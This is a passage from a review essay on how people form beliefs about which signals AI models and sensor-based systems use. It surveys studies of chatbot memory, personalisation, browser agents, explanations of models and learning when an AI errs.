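WordBot did not carry anything over from one game to the next, but many chat assistants now carry information over between conversations. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, mostly young and highly educated, about ChatGPT's memory and found four kinds of mental model.

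Some participants thought that memory lasted only for one conversation. Others suspected that their chats went into the model's training data, so that other users might one day see what they had written. Still others thought that the system processed what they wrote. One participant thought it added the earlier dialogue to each new question, while another thought it picked out important points and kept them in a separate memory, which is close to how ChatGPT's stored notes work. Some people said they did not know, and one was unsure whether there was a memory function at all.

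The belief that memory ends with the conversation is true of the earlier messages in a chat, but not of stored notes. People start new chats to reset the assistant, as they did in the study by Degachi and colleagues, but the notes carry over. Someone who does not know about the notes may wrongly think they are starting afresh.

One participant believed that memory stayed within one conversation, but also complained that their past questions about combustion later turned up in unrelated material. The complaint contradicts the belief unless this all happened in one long chat.

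Most of these accounts cover where information goes, and few cover how it affects an answer. In one exception, a participant noticed that ChatGPT announced when it had updated its memory but never which memory it had used, and wondered whether it used all of them by default. Participants also thought about signals they had not deliberately supplied. Two worried that the assistant could infer their location, and another was certain that it could tell his profession from his questions.

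*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on whether people notice personalisation. On five consecutive days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. One group's chatbot received summaries of the previous days' conversations. Another group's chatbot received a description based on a long questionnaire that participants had filled in beforehand, which the researchers had presented as an eligibility check. A third group's chatbot received neither.

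At the end, participants rated statements such as "The AI assistant seemed to know me well" on a seven-point scale. Compared with the group without personal information, average personalisation ratings were 0.80 points higher in the memory group and 0.94 points higher in the questionnaire group. These differences are fairly large, so people did notice a change.

But they may not have been responding only to the personal information. Both personalised chatbots also had hidden instructions on how to tailor their answers. On the first day, the memory chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on, yet its users were already less willing to follow advice than people whose chatbot was not personalised. Akbulut and colleagues say the difference in instructions may explain this.

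The ratings measure users' general impression of how well the chatbot knew them, not which information they thought it had used. Someone could give a high rating because the chatbot mentioned yesterday's argument with a sister, or because it skilfully repeated what they had said a minute ago. The researchers also invited comments on how participants felt about the chatbot's use of their information, but participants could feel comfortable with that use without knowing what information was involved.

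### Beliefs about what an assistant is and can do

Other research that uses the term "mental model" is less directly about signals. Liu, Ma and Yao (2026), in *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor?*, asked 345 people to imagine buying headphones through an ordinary results page, an AI-generated summary or a simulated chat. The products were the same in all three. Participants chose words to describe the system's role, and the researchers used these answers to sort participants into three groups. The group that saw the system as an advisor included 31.3% of those shown the chat and 17.4% of those shown the results page. The interface changed the role people gave the system, but the researchers did not ask what information participants thought the system used.

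*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) is a study of what users believe assistants can do. The researchers watched 31 people use Operator and Manus, two assistants that can operate a web browser to carry out tasks. None of the participants had used such an agent before. Each did two tasks, with up to 20 minutes for each, chosen from planning a holiday, making slides and budgeting $2,000 for personal or professional development.

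Participants generally succeeded and were impressed, but many did not know what to expect from a request. Some gave the agent only the first step of a task, and it treated that step as the whole task. Others thought their first message had to be perfect. One thought they would have to provide source material for the slides and was surprised when the agent did the research itself. Shome and colleagues describe this as a mistake about the agent's abilities, but the participant had underestimated what information it could draw on.

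Fourteen people ran into at least one error. When Operator froze without a message, some blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. Manus showed a detailed log of its actions, but this did not give people a clear account of the process. Several ignored the log, and one wondered whether turning the display off would make the agent faster.

Some participants also noticed that the agents lacked information about them. An experienced traveller received advice suited to a first trip abroad, and someone who knew little about bats got slides with almost no text. Another participant said such gaps arise because some facts seem too obvious to mention: "So it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it".

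## Where do beliefs about an assistant's signals come from?

Users rarely see how an assistant reaches a decision, so their beliefs about its signals must come from elsewhere. They may project, assuming that the assistant uses the same cues they would. They may reason from the data a device shows them. Or they may have a general preference for certain kinds of explanation, such as those with a single cause. All three probably play a part, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. One difficulty for projection is that people often expect a machine to ignore things a human would consider.

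### What people add to a sensor reading

The office workers' mistake about the calendar looks like projection, since some of them checked the calendar themselves before a visit. But they also often named the keyboard and mouse as signals, even though they didn't use typing as a cue themselves.

In *This has to be the cats*, Tolmie, Crabtree and colleagues (2016) watched people use their own knowledge to interpret sensor data from their homes. The researchers put sensors for temperature, humidity, light, motion and electricity use into three British homes for two months. After three or four weeks, a researcher visited each household and asked its members to talk through graphs of the data.

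In one home, the motion sensors registered movement at noon, when everyone was out. Susannah and Frank decided it had to be the cats. The first movement lasted about eight minutes, which seemed long for a cat, so Susannah went over where the cats slept and when they usually got up. In another home, Connie saw that the kitchen got colder on certain days. She blamed Andrew, who left the garage door open when he worked in the garage. The sensor measured only temperature, and Connie explained the readings using what she knew about the door, the corridor between the garage and the kitchen, and Andrew's habits.

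This is close to projection, but one step is missing. Connie was explaining what had happened in her house, not claiming that the sensor had detected Andrew. To project, she would also have to expect a heating system with that sensor to work out that the garage door was open. Tolmie and colleagues did not study a system that made decisions, so they could not observe whether anyone took this step. People may be tempted to take it. Becky, looking at temperature and humidity data from her kitchen, said, "You can see when Ron comes home." Software might recognise cooking from such data, but it would need to know the household to tell that Ron was the cook. Someone who can see his return in a graph without effort could easily forget that.

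People also came up with these explanations very easily. Andrew thought the bathroom humidity would show which of them had showered, because he took longer showers, and Connie agreed. Then she noticed that he had been away on the day in question, so she had caused the humidity peak herself. She immediately offered a new explanation, joking that she must have been enjoying a long shower without him. Users of an assistant seldom come across a fact that contradicts their theory, as Andrew's absence did here.

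All three households belonged to members of the research project, although not to the people who installed the sensors or did the interviews. The researcher also asked the residents to explain the graphs, so they may have offered more explanations than they would have on their own.

Language models can now write this kind of story for the user. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) audits model-written explanations of personal sensor data for claims that go beyond the evidence. It describes such data as an indirect and incomplete stand-in for what people experience. A model that received Connie's temperature graph without knowing about the garage would have to guess at the cause. If the guess was fluently written, she might pick up a belief about her house or the system that she would never have formed herself.

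### What the device lets people see

Owners of activity trackers (wristbands and watches that record movement) have much more information than a visitor glancing at a door display. Rader and Slaker (2017), in *The importance of visibility for folk theories of sensor data*, asked 30 of them to list "information that an activity tracker knows". A free list like this lets people write whatever occurs to them, without the researcher suggesting any particular sensor.

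Rader and Slaker found that people's folk theories depended on what they could see while using their trackers. Some of what they saw showed that one type of data depended on another, and some was evidence of what a tracker could record. The tracker's feedback also led people to speculate about how it worked.

Suppose a runner notices that the calorie count on her fitness tracker rises with her steps and also changes when she corrects her weight in the settings. These observations give her good grounds for believing that the tracker uses both, which is a belief about combining signals. She can form it without knowing how she would estimate calories herself.

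Watching numbers change together can also mislead people. *Data Engagement Reconsidered* (2021), a study of people who used automatic stress trackers, found that many did not know how the trackers worked. One participant doubted that the stress score was based on heart rate. Another noticed that his heart rate had been high during exercise while his stress score stayed normal.

His observation was sound, but it doesn't rule out that the score used heart rate. The devices sensed stress only when the wearer was still. A rule that uses heart rate at rest and ignores it during movement would produce what he saw. In this report's terms, heart rate and movement would interact. He could not have discovered that by comparing heart rate with the score unless he also tracked when he was moving.

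A third participant wondered why his stress data usually disappeared at 11 o'clock. He didn't realise that he tended to be moving around at that time until the researchers explained it. The pattern he had noticed was real, but it depended on his movement rather than the time.

The participants also compared the scores with how stressed they felt. When the two didn't match, they came to distrust the device, and some stopped paying attention to it. They were reasoning from what the device showed them, but their own idea of stress also influenced how they judged the score, so projection and visibility can both shape the same person's beliefs.

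The office workers soon forgot most of the new signals on their screen, so showing people a signal does not guarantee that they will remember it. A tracker's owner may remember better because she can repeatedly compare two numbers and see both change.

### One cause or several

Psychologists have also studied which explanations people find satisfying when no device is involved. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007), students read about an alien with two symptoms, sore minttels (an invented body part) and purple spots. One disease always caused both symptoms, while two others each caused one of them. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

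That choice is reasonable if the diseases are about equally common, because catching one uncommon disease is then more likely than catching two. So in a second experiment, with 144 students, Lombrozo also gave the number of aliens with each disease. In one version, 50 aliens out of 750 had the disease that caused both symptoms, 268 had the second disease and 280 had the third. If the second and third diseases occur independently, the number of aliens with both is

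750 × (268/750) × (280/750) ≈ 100

The pair is therefore twice as likely as the single disease. Across eight versions with different numbers, students chose the pair more often as it became more likely. As a group, though, they chose as if they had assumed, before considering the numbers, that the single disease was about four times as likely as the pair. Even when the pair was ten times as likely, more than a third preferred the single disease. Most students could do the arithmetic, since 69% solved a separate problem that required it.

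Lombrozo found that people gave up this preference when the figures left no doubt that the complex explanation was more likely. But people who had settled on a simple, unlikely explanation could later overestimate how common its cause was. Similarly, a visitor who has decided that talking turns a display red might later remember more talking than there was.

*The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker* notes that psychologists often use alien illnesses to stop people relying on prior knowledge. When people judge a real device, prior knowledge is much of what they have to work with, so we can't safely conclude that they will usually believe an assistant uses only one signal.

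Results also look different for more familiar events. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, describe earlier work by Zemla and colleagues, who asked questions such as why China's population was not falling after 35 years of a one-child policy. People preferred answers that gave more reasons. Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains.

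They tested this with short stories about a university, a company, an employee and a baseball team. Some people read one detail, such as the university's place in a ranking, and others read three. When asked how complex a satisfying explanation would be on a nine-point scale, people who read three details averaged 5.59 and those who read one averaged 4.95. A later version gave everyone two details and made some stories more complex by mixing good news with bad. The results were similar, at 5.67 for the mixed stories and 5.15 for the others, so the number of details cannot fully explain the difference.

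The most useful result for beliefs about signals comes from a study in which 201 people wrote their own explanations of stories, some simple and some with three details. Raters who did not know which version each person had read judged the explanations of the three-detail stories to be more complex. These explanations were also longer, at about 31 words against 26, but they contained an average of 1.29 causes against 1.26 for the simple stories, which was not a statistically significant difference. People had mostly elaborated on the causes they gave instead of adding new ones.

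Someone who finds an assistant complicated might likewise give a long explanation of how it listens to conversations without mentioning a second signal. But when 523 people rated other people's explanations, they were generally more satisfied with the more complex ones. Each additional point of complexity raised satisfaction by 0.52 points for the complex stories and 0.24 for the simple ones. People may therefore accept an explanation involving many signals even if they would not have come up with it themselves.

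In one everyday example, Frank and Susannah added a second cause only when the first did not fully explain what they saw. Frank guessed that a peak in their bathroom's light and humidity readings came from a late shower, but then saw that it had lasted longer than his showers do. Susannah suggested that he had also shaved.

People's preference for a single cause also depends on how the causes work together. Liquin and Lombrozo gave 544 adults a simple and a complex explanation with one of three causal structures. The preference for one cause was strongest when there were two independent effects to explain, as with the alien's symptoms. It was modest when there was one effect and the complex explanation gave two causes that were enough together to produce it. When each of the two causes was enough by itself, people preferred the complex explanation.

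An assistant's decision is usually a single effect, so the alien experiments probably overstate how strongly people will favour one signal. In the weighted sum from the first section, talking alone is enough for "busy", while constant typing and a calendar event are enough only together. If Liquin and Lombrozo's result carries over, a visitor who sees "busy" and cannot hear anything will lean slightly towards talking. Under the priority list, talking and a calendar event are each enough alone, and a visitor who knows of both will want to mention both. People would then underestimate the number of signals when the assistant adds them up, and name two when it had used only one.

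Users may also overlook the absence of a signal as a cause. Neuroscience News reports that people in research by Vrantsidis favoured one-cause explanations, and that she stresses the need to consider absent or unmentioned causes. For example, a display may turn green partly because nobody is talking, but silence does not seem like something a microphone has detected.

These findings are consistent with the office workers' long lists of sensors, because the experiments mostly concern one event, whereas the workers had to explain a device they had seen many times. A person can attribute what the device does to the phone on Monday, voices on Tuesday and the calendar on Wednesday, and so name three signals without ever thinking that two of them worked together. The workers who described a list of yes-or-no rules thought the display worked this way. A preference for single causes may therefore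 lead people to believe that a device uses many signals and combines them with a priority list.

People also have expectations about machines in particular. Lim and Oppenheimer cite research in which adults, and children as young as six, assumed that a machine that did many different things was more complex inside. On that basis, people should expect a chat assistant to be more complex inside than a door display that only changes colour.

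### Why people think machines leave things out

People do not simply project their own cues onto an algorithm that judges people, because they expect it to overlook things a human judge would consider. In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) studied decisions about employees and found that people thought an algorithm's decisions were less fair than identical decisions by a human. They saw the algorithm as reductionistic, meaning that it turned a person's qualities into numbers and ignored the context.

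Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found something similar in medicine. Across nine studies, people were less willing to use care from an AI than from a human. The researchers attribute this mainly to "uniqueness neglect", the concern that an AI is less able than a person to account for a patient's particular characteristics and circumstances. This reluctance was stronger among people who considered themselves more unique.

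The concern went away when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, or when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision. In NYU's *Patients trust doctors over medical AI* (2019), Bonezzi also says that care which seems more personalised can reduce the fear. A brief description can therefore change what people believe a system takes into account before they have seen it do anything. People also can't have been relying only on an estimate of how many inputs the AI used, since the same kind of AI seemed adequate for other patients.

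A system can use hundreds of measurements and still neglect what is unusual about someone, so these studies are not necessarily evidence that people think algorithms use few signals. Suppose a medical program adds the same number of points for a slow pulse in every patient. A marathon runner may object that her slow pulse is a sign of fitness, even if she knows the program has her training records. She is objecting to a missing interaction, meaning that the program does not use one signal to interpret another.

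Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) say in their reply to critics, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, that resistance to AI is one of several considerations when people choose a provider. In a compensatory decision, strength on one point can make up for weakness on another, as in a weighted sum. So a patient may believe that a program ignores her circumstances and still choose it because it makes fewer mistakes.

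The office worker who thought the manager set the display by hand also doubted that a computer could take everything into account, while the man in the sensor-filled apartment overestimated what his reminders could do.

People may project only the cues they think a machine could record, which would reconcile these findings. Calendar entries and the sound of voices seem easy for a computer to pick up, but the urgency of a conversation and the reasons for a poor year at work do not. This would explain why office workers thought the display used a calendar and why employees thought an algorithm missed their circumstances. But this explanation came after the findings, so it needs to be tested separately.

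If it is right, the results of Newman and Longoni and their colleagues, published before chat assistants were in common use, may also be going out of date. People can describe their circumstances to a chat assistant in ordinary words, and in the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, people noticed when a chatbot tailored its answers to them. People who are used to this may think a machine can consider much more than a number on a form, although they may still doubt that it weighs what they say correctly.

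### The phone that seems to listen

Many people believe their phone listens to their conversations to choose advertisements. Suppose a woman talks to a friend about tents and sees an advertisement for tents that evening. The advertisement may have appeared because she looked up a campsite last week, or because her friend searched for tents on the woman's home network. The shop may be advertising to everyone in the area because summer is coming. It may also be a coincidence that stands out because she is unlikely to remember the conversations that no advertisement followed.

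Her belief credits one vivid sensor, the microphone, with what a mixture of other data could explain. This fits a taste for single causes but isn't strong evidence for it, because the other accounts predict the same belief. Projection predicts it because a person who wanted to know what she might buy could find out by eavesdropping. Visibility does too, because she knows that the phone has a microphone and has heard it answer spoken questions, but she sees almost nothing of the data that advertisers exchange.

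People may also underestimate what those other data can reveal. In *Normative and Non-Social Beliefs about Sensor Data*, Rader (2022) studied how people reacted to unexpected but plausible inferences from wearable and smart home device data. If someone doesn't expect ordinary data to reveal an interest in camping, secret listening will seem like the only explanation.

Someone who believes her phone listens to her may think that it also tracks her searches and location, and that the advertiser combines all three. She would answer "yes" to a survey that asked only whether phones listen, and so would someone who thought the advertiser relied on the microphone alone.

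### When each account predicts one signal or many

The accounts are easier to tell apart in situations where they lead to different beliefs.

| Account | Belief in several signals is likely when | Belief in one signal, or few, is likely when |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | The user would consider several cues and thinks a machine could record them | The user would rely on a single cue |
| Visibility | The device shows several kinds of data that change together | One sensor or number is prominent and the rest are hidden |
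| Taste in explanations | The user is explaining many occasions, or several causes would each have been enough | The user is explaining one occasion and one cause covers it |
| Perceived reductionism | Someone describes the system as personalised, or it only supports a human | The decision is about the user and depends on things that seem hard to measure |

A home assistant might dim the living-room lights in the evening based on the time, the daylight and how much people are moving about, while its app shows only a clock. A father who uses it might dim the lights himself when the children are noisy and it is getting dark. If he projects his own habits onto the assistant, he will think it uses sound and daylight. If he reasons from the app, he will think it uses the time. If he likes simple explanations, he will pick one cause each evening, but he may pick a different one the next day and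 eventually name them all.

He might also notice that the lights stay bright when his sister's family visits. The clock can't explain that, so he has a reason to add a second signal. Projection would lead him to guess noise, but the assistant actually responds to movement, and a lively evening has both. He would then correctly believe that the assistant uses more than one signal, but be wrong about what the second one is.

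## Can users predict what a multi-signal system will do?

People can learn to predict a system that uses several signals, but this gets harder with more features to track. In experiments on apartment prices, people predicted a model best when they could see that it used two features, and worst when they could see how it used eight. Explanations can also help people describe a system without helping them predict it.

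Tullio and colleagues did not test whether the office workers they studied could predict the door display, but researchers have since directly tested whether users can predict other systems.

### "Why" and "why not" explanations

*Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) reports two early online experiments with a total of 211 people. The system they used had three sensor inputs and a decision tree, in which the result of each check determines the next one. Participants studied 24 examples of the system's decisions, and some participants also received explanations. They then took tests in which they had to fill in a missing input or output.

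A "why" explanation gives the reasons for what a system did, and a "why not" explanation gives the reasons it did not do something else. The office display can illustrate the difference. As a decision tree, it first checks for talking and shows free if there is none. If there is talking, it checks the calendar and shows busy if there is an event and free if there is not.

Suppose the manager is chatting with someone, her calendar is empty, and the display shows free.

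- Why does it show free? Because there is talking but no calendar event.
- Why does it not show busy? Because there is no calendar event.

Both answers are true, but the first mentions both features because it follows the whole path through the tree, while the second mentions only the feature that would have to change. A visitor who has read only the second answer could conclude that only the calendar matters. She would then mispredict the display in just one of the four possible situations, when there is an event but no talking.

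A test with a missing input makes a visitor reason backwards from the display. If the display shows free while people are talking, there cannot be an event on the calendar. If it shows free and the office is silent, there may or may not be one. A visitor who thinks the display depends only on the calendar would answer "no event" both times, without realizing that her second answer is a guess.

Lim, Dey and Avrahami found that "why" explanations gave people a better understanding of the system and more trust in it. "Why not" explanations led to a poorer understanding, but people who received them still performed adequately. We would expect this if "why not" explanations taught people only part of the rule, because part of a rule is often enough to get the right answer.

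### Two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, varied both the number of features and whether people could see how the system used them. They ran four online experiments with 3,800 people in total. In each one, a statistical model estimated the selling prices of apartments, which in most of the experiments were on the Upper West Side of New York. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area:

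price = fixed amount + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

The other version added six features: the number of bedrooms, the total number of rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Both versions are weighted sums, but they produce a price instead of comparing the total with a threshold. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the model's estimates.

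All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The researchers also chose ordinary apartments for which both versions of the model gave the same estimate, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including one group without a model. The others practised on ten apartments, for which they saw the model's estimate and the actual price. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed the model's estimate, saw it, and estimated the price themselves.

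People who could see the two-feature model guessed its estimates more accurately than the other groups. Those who could see the eight-feature model did worst, behind even the people who could not see the weights. The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices typical of the United States as a whole, and found the same results.

The people with the most complete explanation made the worst predictions. They could see every feature and weight, and they had correctly answered a question about how many features the model used. But to predict a price exactly, they had to multiply eight numbers by their weights and add the results. People who could not see the weights could not attempt this calculation, but they could guess from the practice examples and a general sense of what apartments cost.

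For the ordinary apartments, the six extra features never changed the rounded estimate, so the experiment measured how much harder a longer description made prediction, not how well people would predict a system whose behaviour really depends on eight features. The particular features may also have affected the result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that the eight-feature model subtracted money for each additional room, to offset overlap with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants may have found this confusing or thought it was a mistake.

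In a pilot study, participants priced each apartment before seeing the model's estimate. Those who could see the two-feature model gave prices closer to that estimate. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the model's weights from earlier apartments and were using them, unprompted, to set their own prices.

### Knowing the rule and missing its mistakes

If people can predict a model's estimate, we might expect them to notice when it is absurd. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this by ending their first two experiments with two odd apartments. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers made up, had three.

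The model's estimates for these apartments were much too high. It added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment raised the estimate as much as 350 extra square feet would. A sensible buyer would consider bathrooms and bedrooms together, because a third bathroom is worth less to someone who lives alone.

Seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment, because they stayed closer to that price than people who could not see the weights. For the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far their prices were from the model's, but people who saw the weights gave prices further from the actual sale price. People with no model priced that apartment more accurately than people with one.

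The participants who could not see the weights guessed too low when they predicted the model's estimate for the odd apartments. They had apparently assumed that the model would take the strange combination of rooms into account, as they would themselves, but it only added up its weighted inputs. Similar projection may have led office workers to think that the door display read the calendar. The participants' mistaken belief about the model may still have improved their own prices, because they could see their low guess when they set a price, and it may have pulled the price down.

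In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard about a model. They then saw its estimates and could revise their prices. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the odd estimates. They may have been more likely to notice that an apartment was unusual because they had first looked at each one on its own.

The fourth experiment tested that idea with 800 people and only the two-feature model. The researchers stopped asking participants to guess the model's estimate, so that an earlier guess could not influence the price. Again, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated estimates. But when a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the groups no longer differed significantly.

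Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the details of a visible model probably distract people from the case in front of them. That fits the results, although a model with two weights gives people little to read. Perhaps people are also less careful when a rule looks sensible, and bathrooms and floor area are reasonable things to base a price on. The red message would counteract that too, because it pointed out the unusual configuration and included a request to consider it.

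People did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments when they could see its simple rule, even though they would have done better by accepting its estimates. In the first experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their prices differed from the two models' estimates by about the same amount. The second experiment did not find a significant difference in confidence either.

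### Learning when a system fails

A person who relies on an assistant may not need to predict everything it does, as long as they know when it is likely to be wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn this, using a game set on an assembly line. Players decided whether each object was defective. They could accept a recommendation from an AI system called Marvin or press a "compute" button to use the right answer instead.

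Accepting a correct recommendation from Marvin earned four cents, accepting a wrong one cost sixteen, and pressing the button earned nothing, so accepting made money on average only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. Defects were assigned to objects at random, so players could not work out for themselves which objects were defective and could do well only by learning which ones Marvin got wrong.

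For one player, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. She could see each object's size, shape and colour. After an early mistake, she began to override Marvin on small red circles, but she kept accepting its recommendations on small blue ones. She eventually learned to override those too, then made a mistake on another small red circle. She began treating all small circles alike only after that. Most of her mistakes came before the 45th round.

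At first she believed that size, shape and colour all mattered, when only size and shape did. An interviewer who judged her understanding by counting the features she named would have thought she understood less as her theory became more accurate.

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of complexity by varying the condition under which Marvin failed. In the simpler version, Marvin failed on one combination of two features, such as red squares, while in the harder version it failed on either of two combinations, such as red squares and small circles. Players scored lower in the harder version. Scores also generally fell as players saw more features of each object, because each added feature is another possible cause to consider, even if it is unrelated to the failures.

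But adding features to a single combination raised scores. Bansal and colleagues explain that this made the errors more specific. For example, if Marvin fails only on small red squares rather than on all red squares, it can be trusted on large red ones. Someone who usually accepts the recommendation then loses less, because Marvin fails on fewer kinds of object. The higher scores therefore do not show that people find a three-feature condition easier to discover or describe than a two-feature one.

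The number of features alone is a poor guide to how hard a system will be to work with. "It fails on small red squares" and "it fails on red squares and small circles" both involve three features (colour, shape and size). A user can remember the first as one kind of object, but has to learn the second as two separate exceptions.

Players had more trouble when Marvin's failures were irregular. In some versions, Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that met the condition, but was always right about the others. Players improved over time in these versions, but found it harder to learn when to trust Marvin. In another version, it failed on 85% of the objects that met the condition and 15% of those that did not. Players hardly improved, and only about half of them chose correctly, even late in the game.

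The payoffs may have contributed to this last result. When Marvin was right about 85% of the objects outside the condition, accepting its recommendation on them was still the better choice, but it earned only one cent on average:

0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1

In the other versions, the same choice always earned four cents. Players in the hardest version therefore had less to gain from learning which recommendations to accept, and an occasional sixteen-cent loss could easily have convinced them they had misunderstood the pattern.

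Even these results probably make learning look easier than it was. Each version had 25 players, and Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who had not played seriously. Some of the players they removed may have tried to find the pattern and failed.

Failures can also seem irregular because the user cannot see all the features that matter. Bansal and colleagues call it a representation mismatch when two cases look the same to a person but differ for the machine. This is why the weighted door display can seem erratic to a visitor who cannot see the manager's keyboard, and an assistant like ProMemAgent has many more hidden signals.

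*Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared how different patterns of AI errors affect the people who work with AI.

### A game agent that adds up rewards

Marvin's players had to discover a pattern for themselves. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) gave people explanations of an agent whose choices combined several considerations, and tested how well they described and predicted it. The 124 participants had no training in AI, and none were computer science majors.

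The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game. Each turn, it had to attack something in one of four areas of a map, which contained forts, towns, cities and other tanks, some friendly and some hostile. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when it or anything friendly took damage.

Through practice, the agent had learned to estimate six kinds of future reward for each possible attack. These were the points from damaging and from destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. It added the six estimates and chose the attack with the highest total. For example, suppose that these are its estimates for two enemy forts, with the other three rewards at zero:

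| Expected reward | Attack the large fort | Attack the small fort |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging enemy forts | +60 | +30 |
| Destroying enemy forts | +70 | +90 |
| Damage to friendly forts later on | −50 | −20 |
| Total | 80 | 100 |

The agent would attack the small fort, although the expected reward for damaging the large one is higher. A person who knew all the rewards but had only a rough idea of their sizes could easily predict the wrong target.

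Anderson and colleagues divided the participants into four groups. One saw no explanations. Another saw saliency maps, which use brighter colours to mark the parts of the game that affected the agent's estimates more. To make the maps, the researchers changed one property of an object, such as its size or whether it was a friend, and measured how much the estimates changed. A third group saw reward bars, which showed the six estimated rewards for each possible attack. The last group saw both the maps and the bars.

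Each participant worked through 14 of the agent's decisions in about two hours. For each one, they predicted what the agent would attack and said why, then saw what it did and any explanation their group received, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. After the last decision, participants described the agent's method in their own words.

The researchers scored these descriptions on four main ideas: that the agent was consistent, that it tried to maximise its score, that it attacked enemies instead of friends, and that it preferred large, healthy targets. Participants could also gain a few points for finer details or lose a few for misconceptions. Those who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither, but those who had seen only one did not.

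Anderson and colleagues found a clearer benefit from the reward bars when they combined the groups. People who saw the bars, with or without saliency maps, gave significantly better descriptions than people who did not. The corresponding advantage for saliency maps was smaller and not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086).

The explanations also drew attention to different things. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the reward bars. All eight people who noticed that the agent overestimated its future penalties for harming friends had also seen the bars. The agent had sometimes attacked friends at random while learning, and it kept predicting penalties for this after the random attacks stopped. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die had seen saliency maps.

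The groups did not rank in the same order on predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations made the fewest correct predictions and the group with none made the most. At four others, at least three quarters of people without explanations were right, so there was little room for explanations to help. At two decisions where the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than random guessing among the four areas. No group clearly improved during the session.

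Reward bars seemed to help participants predict one odd habit. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless a tank was the only enemy on the map. At one decision involving an enemy tank, 77% of participants predicted wrongly, many because they expected the agent to stop a tank that was attacking a friendly city. One person who had not seen the bars explained that "before attacking you need to save your territory first". At all three decisions involving enemy tanks, the two groups with reward bars made the most correct predictions. None of the six bars was for damaging or destroying tanks, so some participants may have inferred that the agent gained nothing by attacking one.

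Participants who had seen reward bars rated mental demand significantly higher, on a 21-point scale, than those who had seen only saliency maps. The screen showed 24 bars, six for each of four possible attacks. People with both explanations also had four times as many rows of saliency maps as people with saliency maps alone, so their difficulties may have come from the number of maps as well as from having to combine two kinds of explanation. They also had at most eight minutes for most decisions.

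People's reasons for each prediction suggest how they used the information. The researchers counted how often people mentioned the current state of the game and how often they tried to predict the next explanation, for example by guessing which attack would have the tallest bars.

| Explanations seen | Mentioned the current game | Predicted the next explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 times | not applicable |
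| Saliency maps | 11.2 times | 1.0 times |
| Reward bars | 9.1 times | 3.5 times |
| Both | 10.4 times | 3.3 times |

These are averages over 14 decisions. People who saw only reward bars mentioned the game significantly less than the others, perhaps because they were thinking about the bars instead of the map. When people with both explanations tried to predict the next one, 91% of their attempts were about the reward bars alone. Only two people ever predicted both kinds of explanation. Most seem to have relied on just one of their two sources of information about the agent when predicting.

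### Why a good description can lead to a bad prediction

At one of the three decisions where participants who saw both explanations did worst, one of them expected the agent to choose a healthy target because it "attacks enemies with more HP" (health points). A participant who saw no explanations predicted the right target, explaining that it had "the lowest health of all of the enemy objects".

The first participant gave the better general description of the agent. Anderson and colleagues awarded points for saying that it preferred healthy targets and deducted points for saying that it focused on weak ones. The agent did usually prefer healthy targets, but in this case the total favoured another choice. When features point in different directions, users cannot predict what a system will do from a true statement about one of them. They also need to know how large each effect is. Constant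 typing, for example, pushes the weighted door display towards busy but is not enough by itself to make it show busy.

Users can know every weight in a system and still fail to predict its output if the calculation is too hard. This happened to the people who could see all the weights in the eight-feature apartment model. A short rule that leaves out the less important features may produce better predictions because people can apply it, but that experiment did not test whether a shortened description of the model would help.

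Describing an agent and predicting it may also take different skills. Among participants who saw no explanation of the game agent, those with at least ten hours' experience of similar games tended to describe it better (a correlation of 0.44), but experience had almost no relation to how well they predicted it (0.09). These figures are rough because they come from only about 30 people, most of them experienced players. Still, they fit the idea that someone can recognise an agent's general strategy without being able to tell which of two similar forts it will attack.

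The timing of the tests could also explain part of the gap. Participants described the agent after seeing all 14 decisions, but made most of their predictions before they had seen all the explanations. If the explanations had been slow to take effect, though, later predictions should have been better than earlier ones, and there was no sign of this. However, the decisions varied so much in difficulty that an improvement would have been hard to detect.

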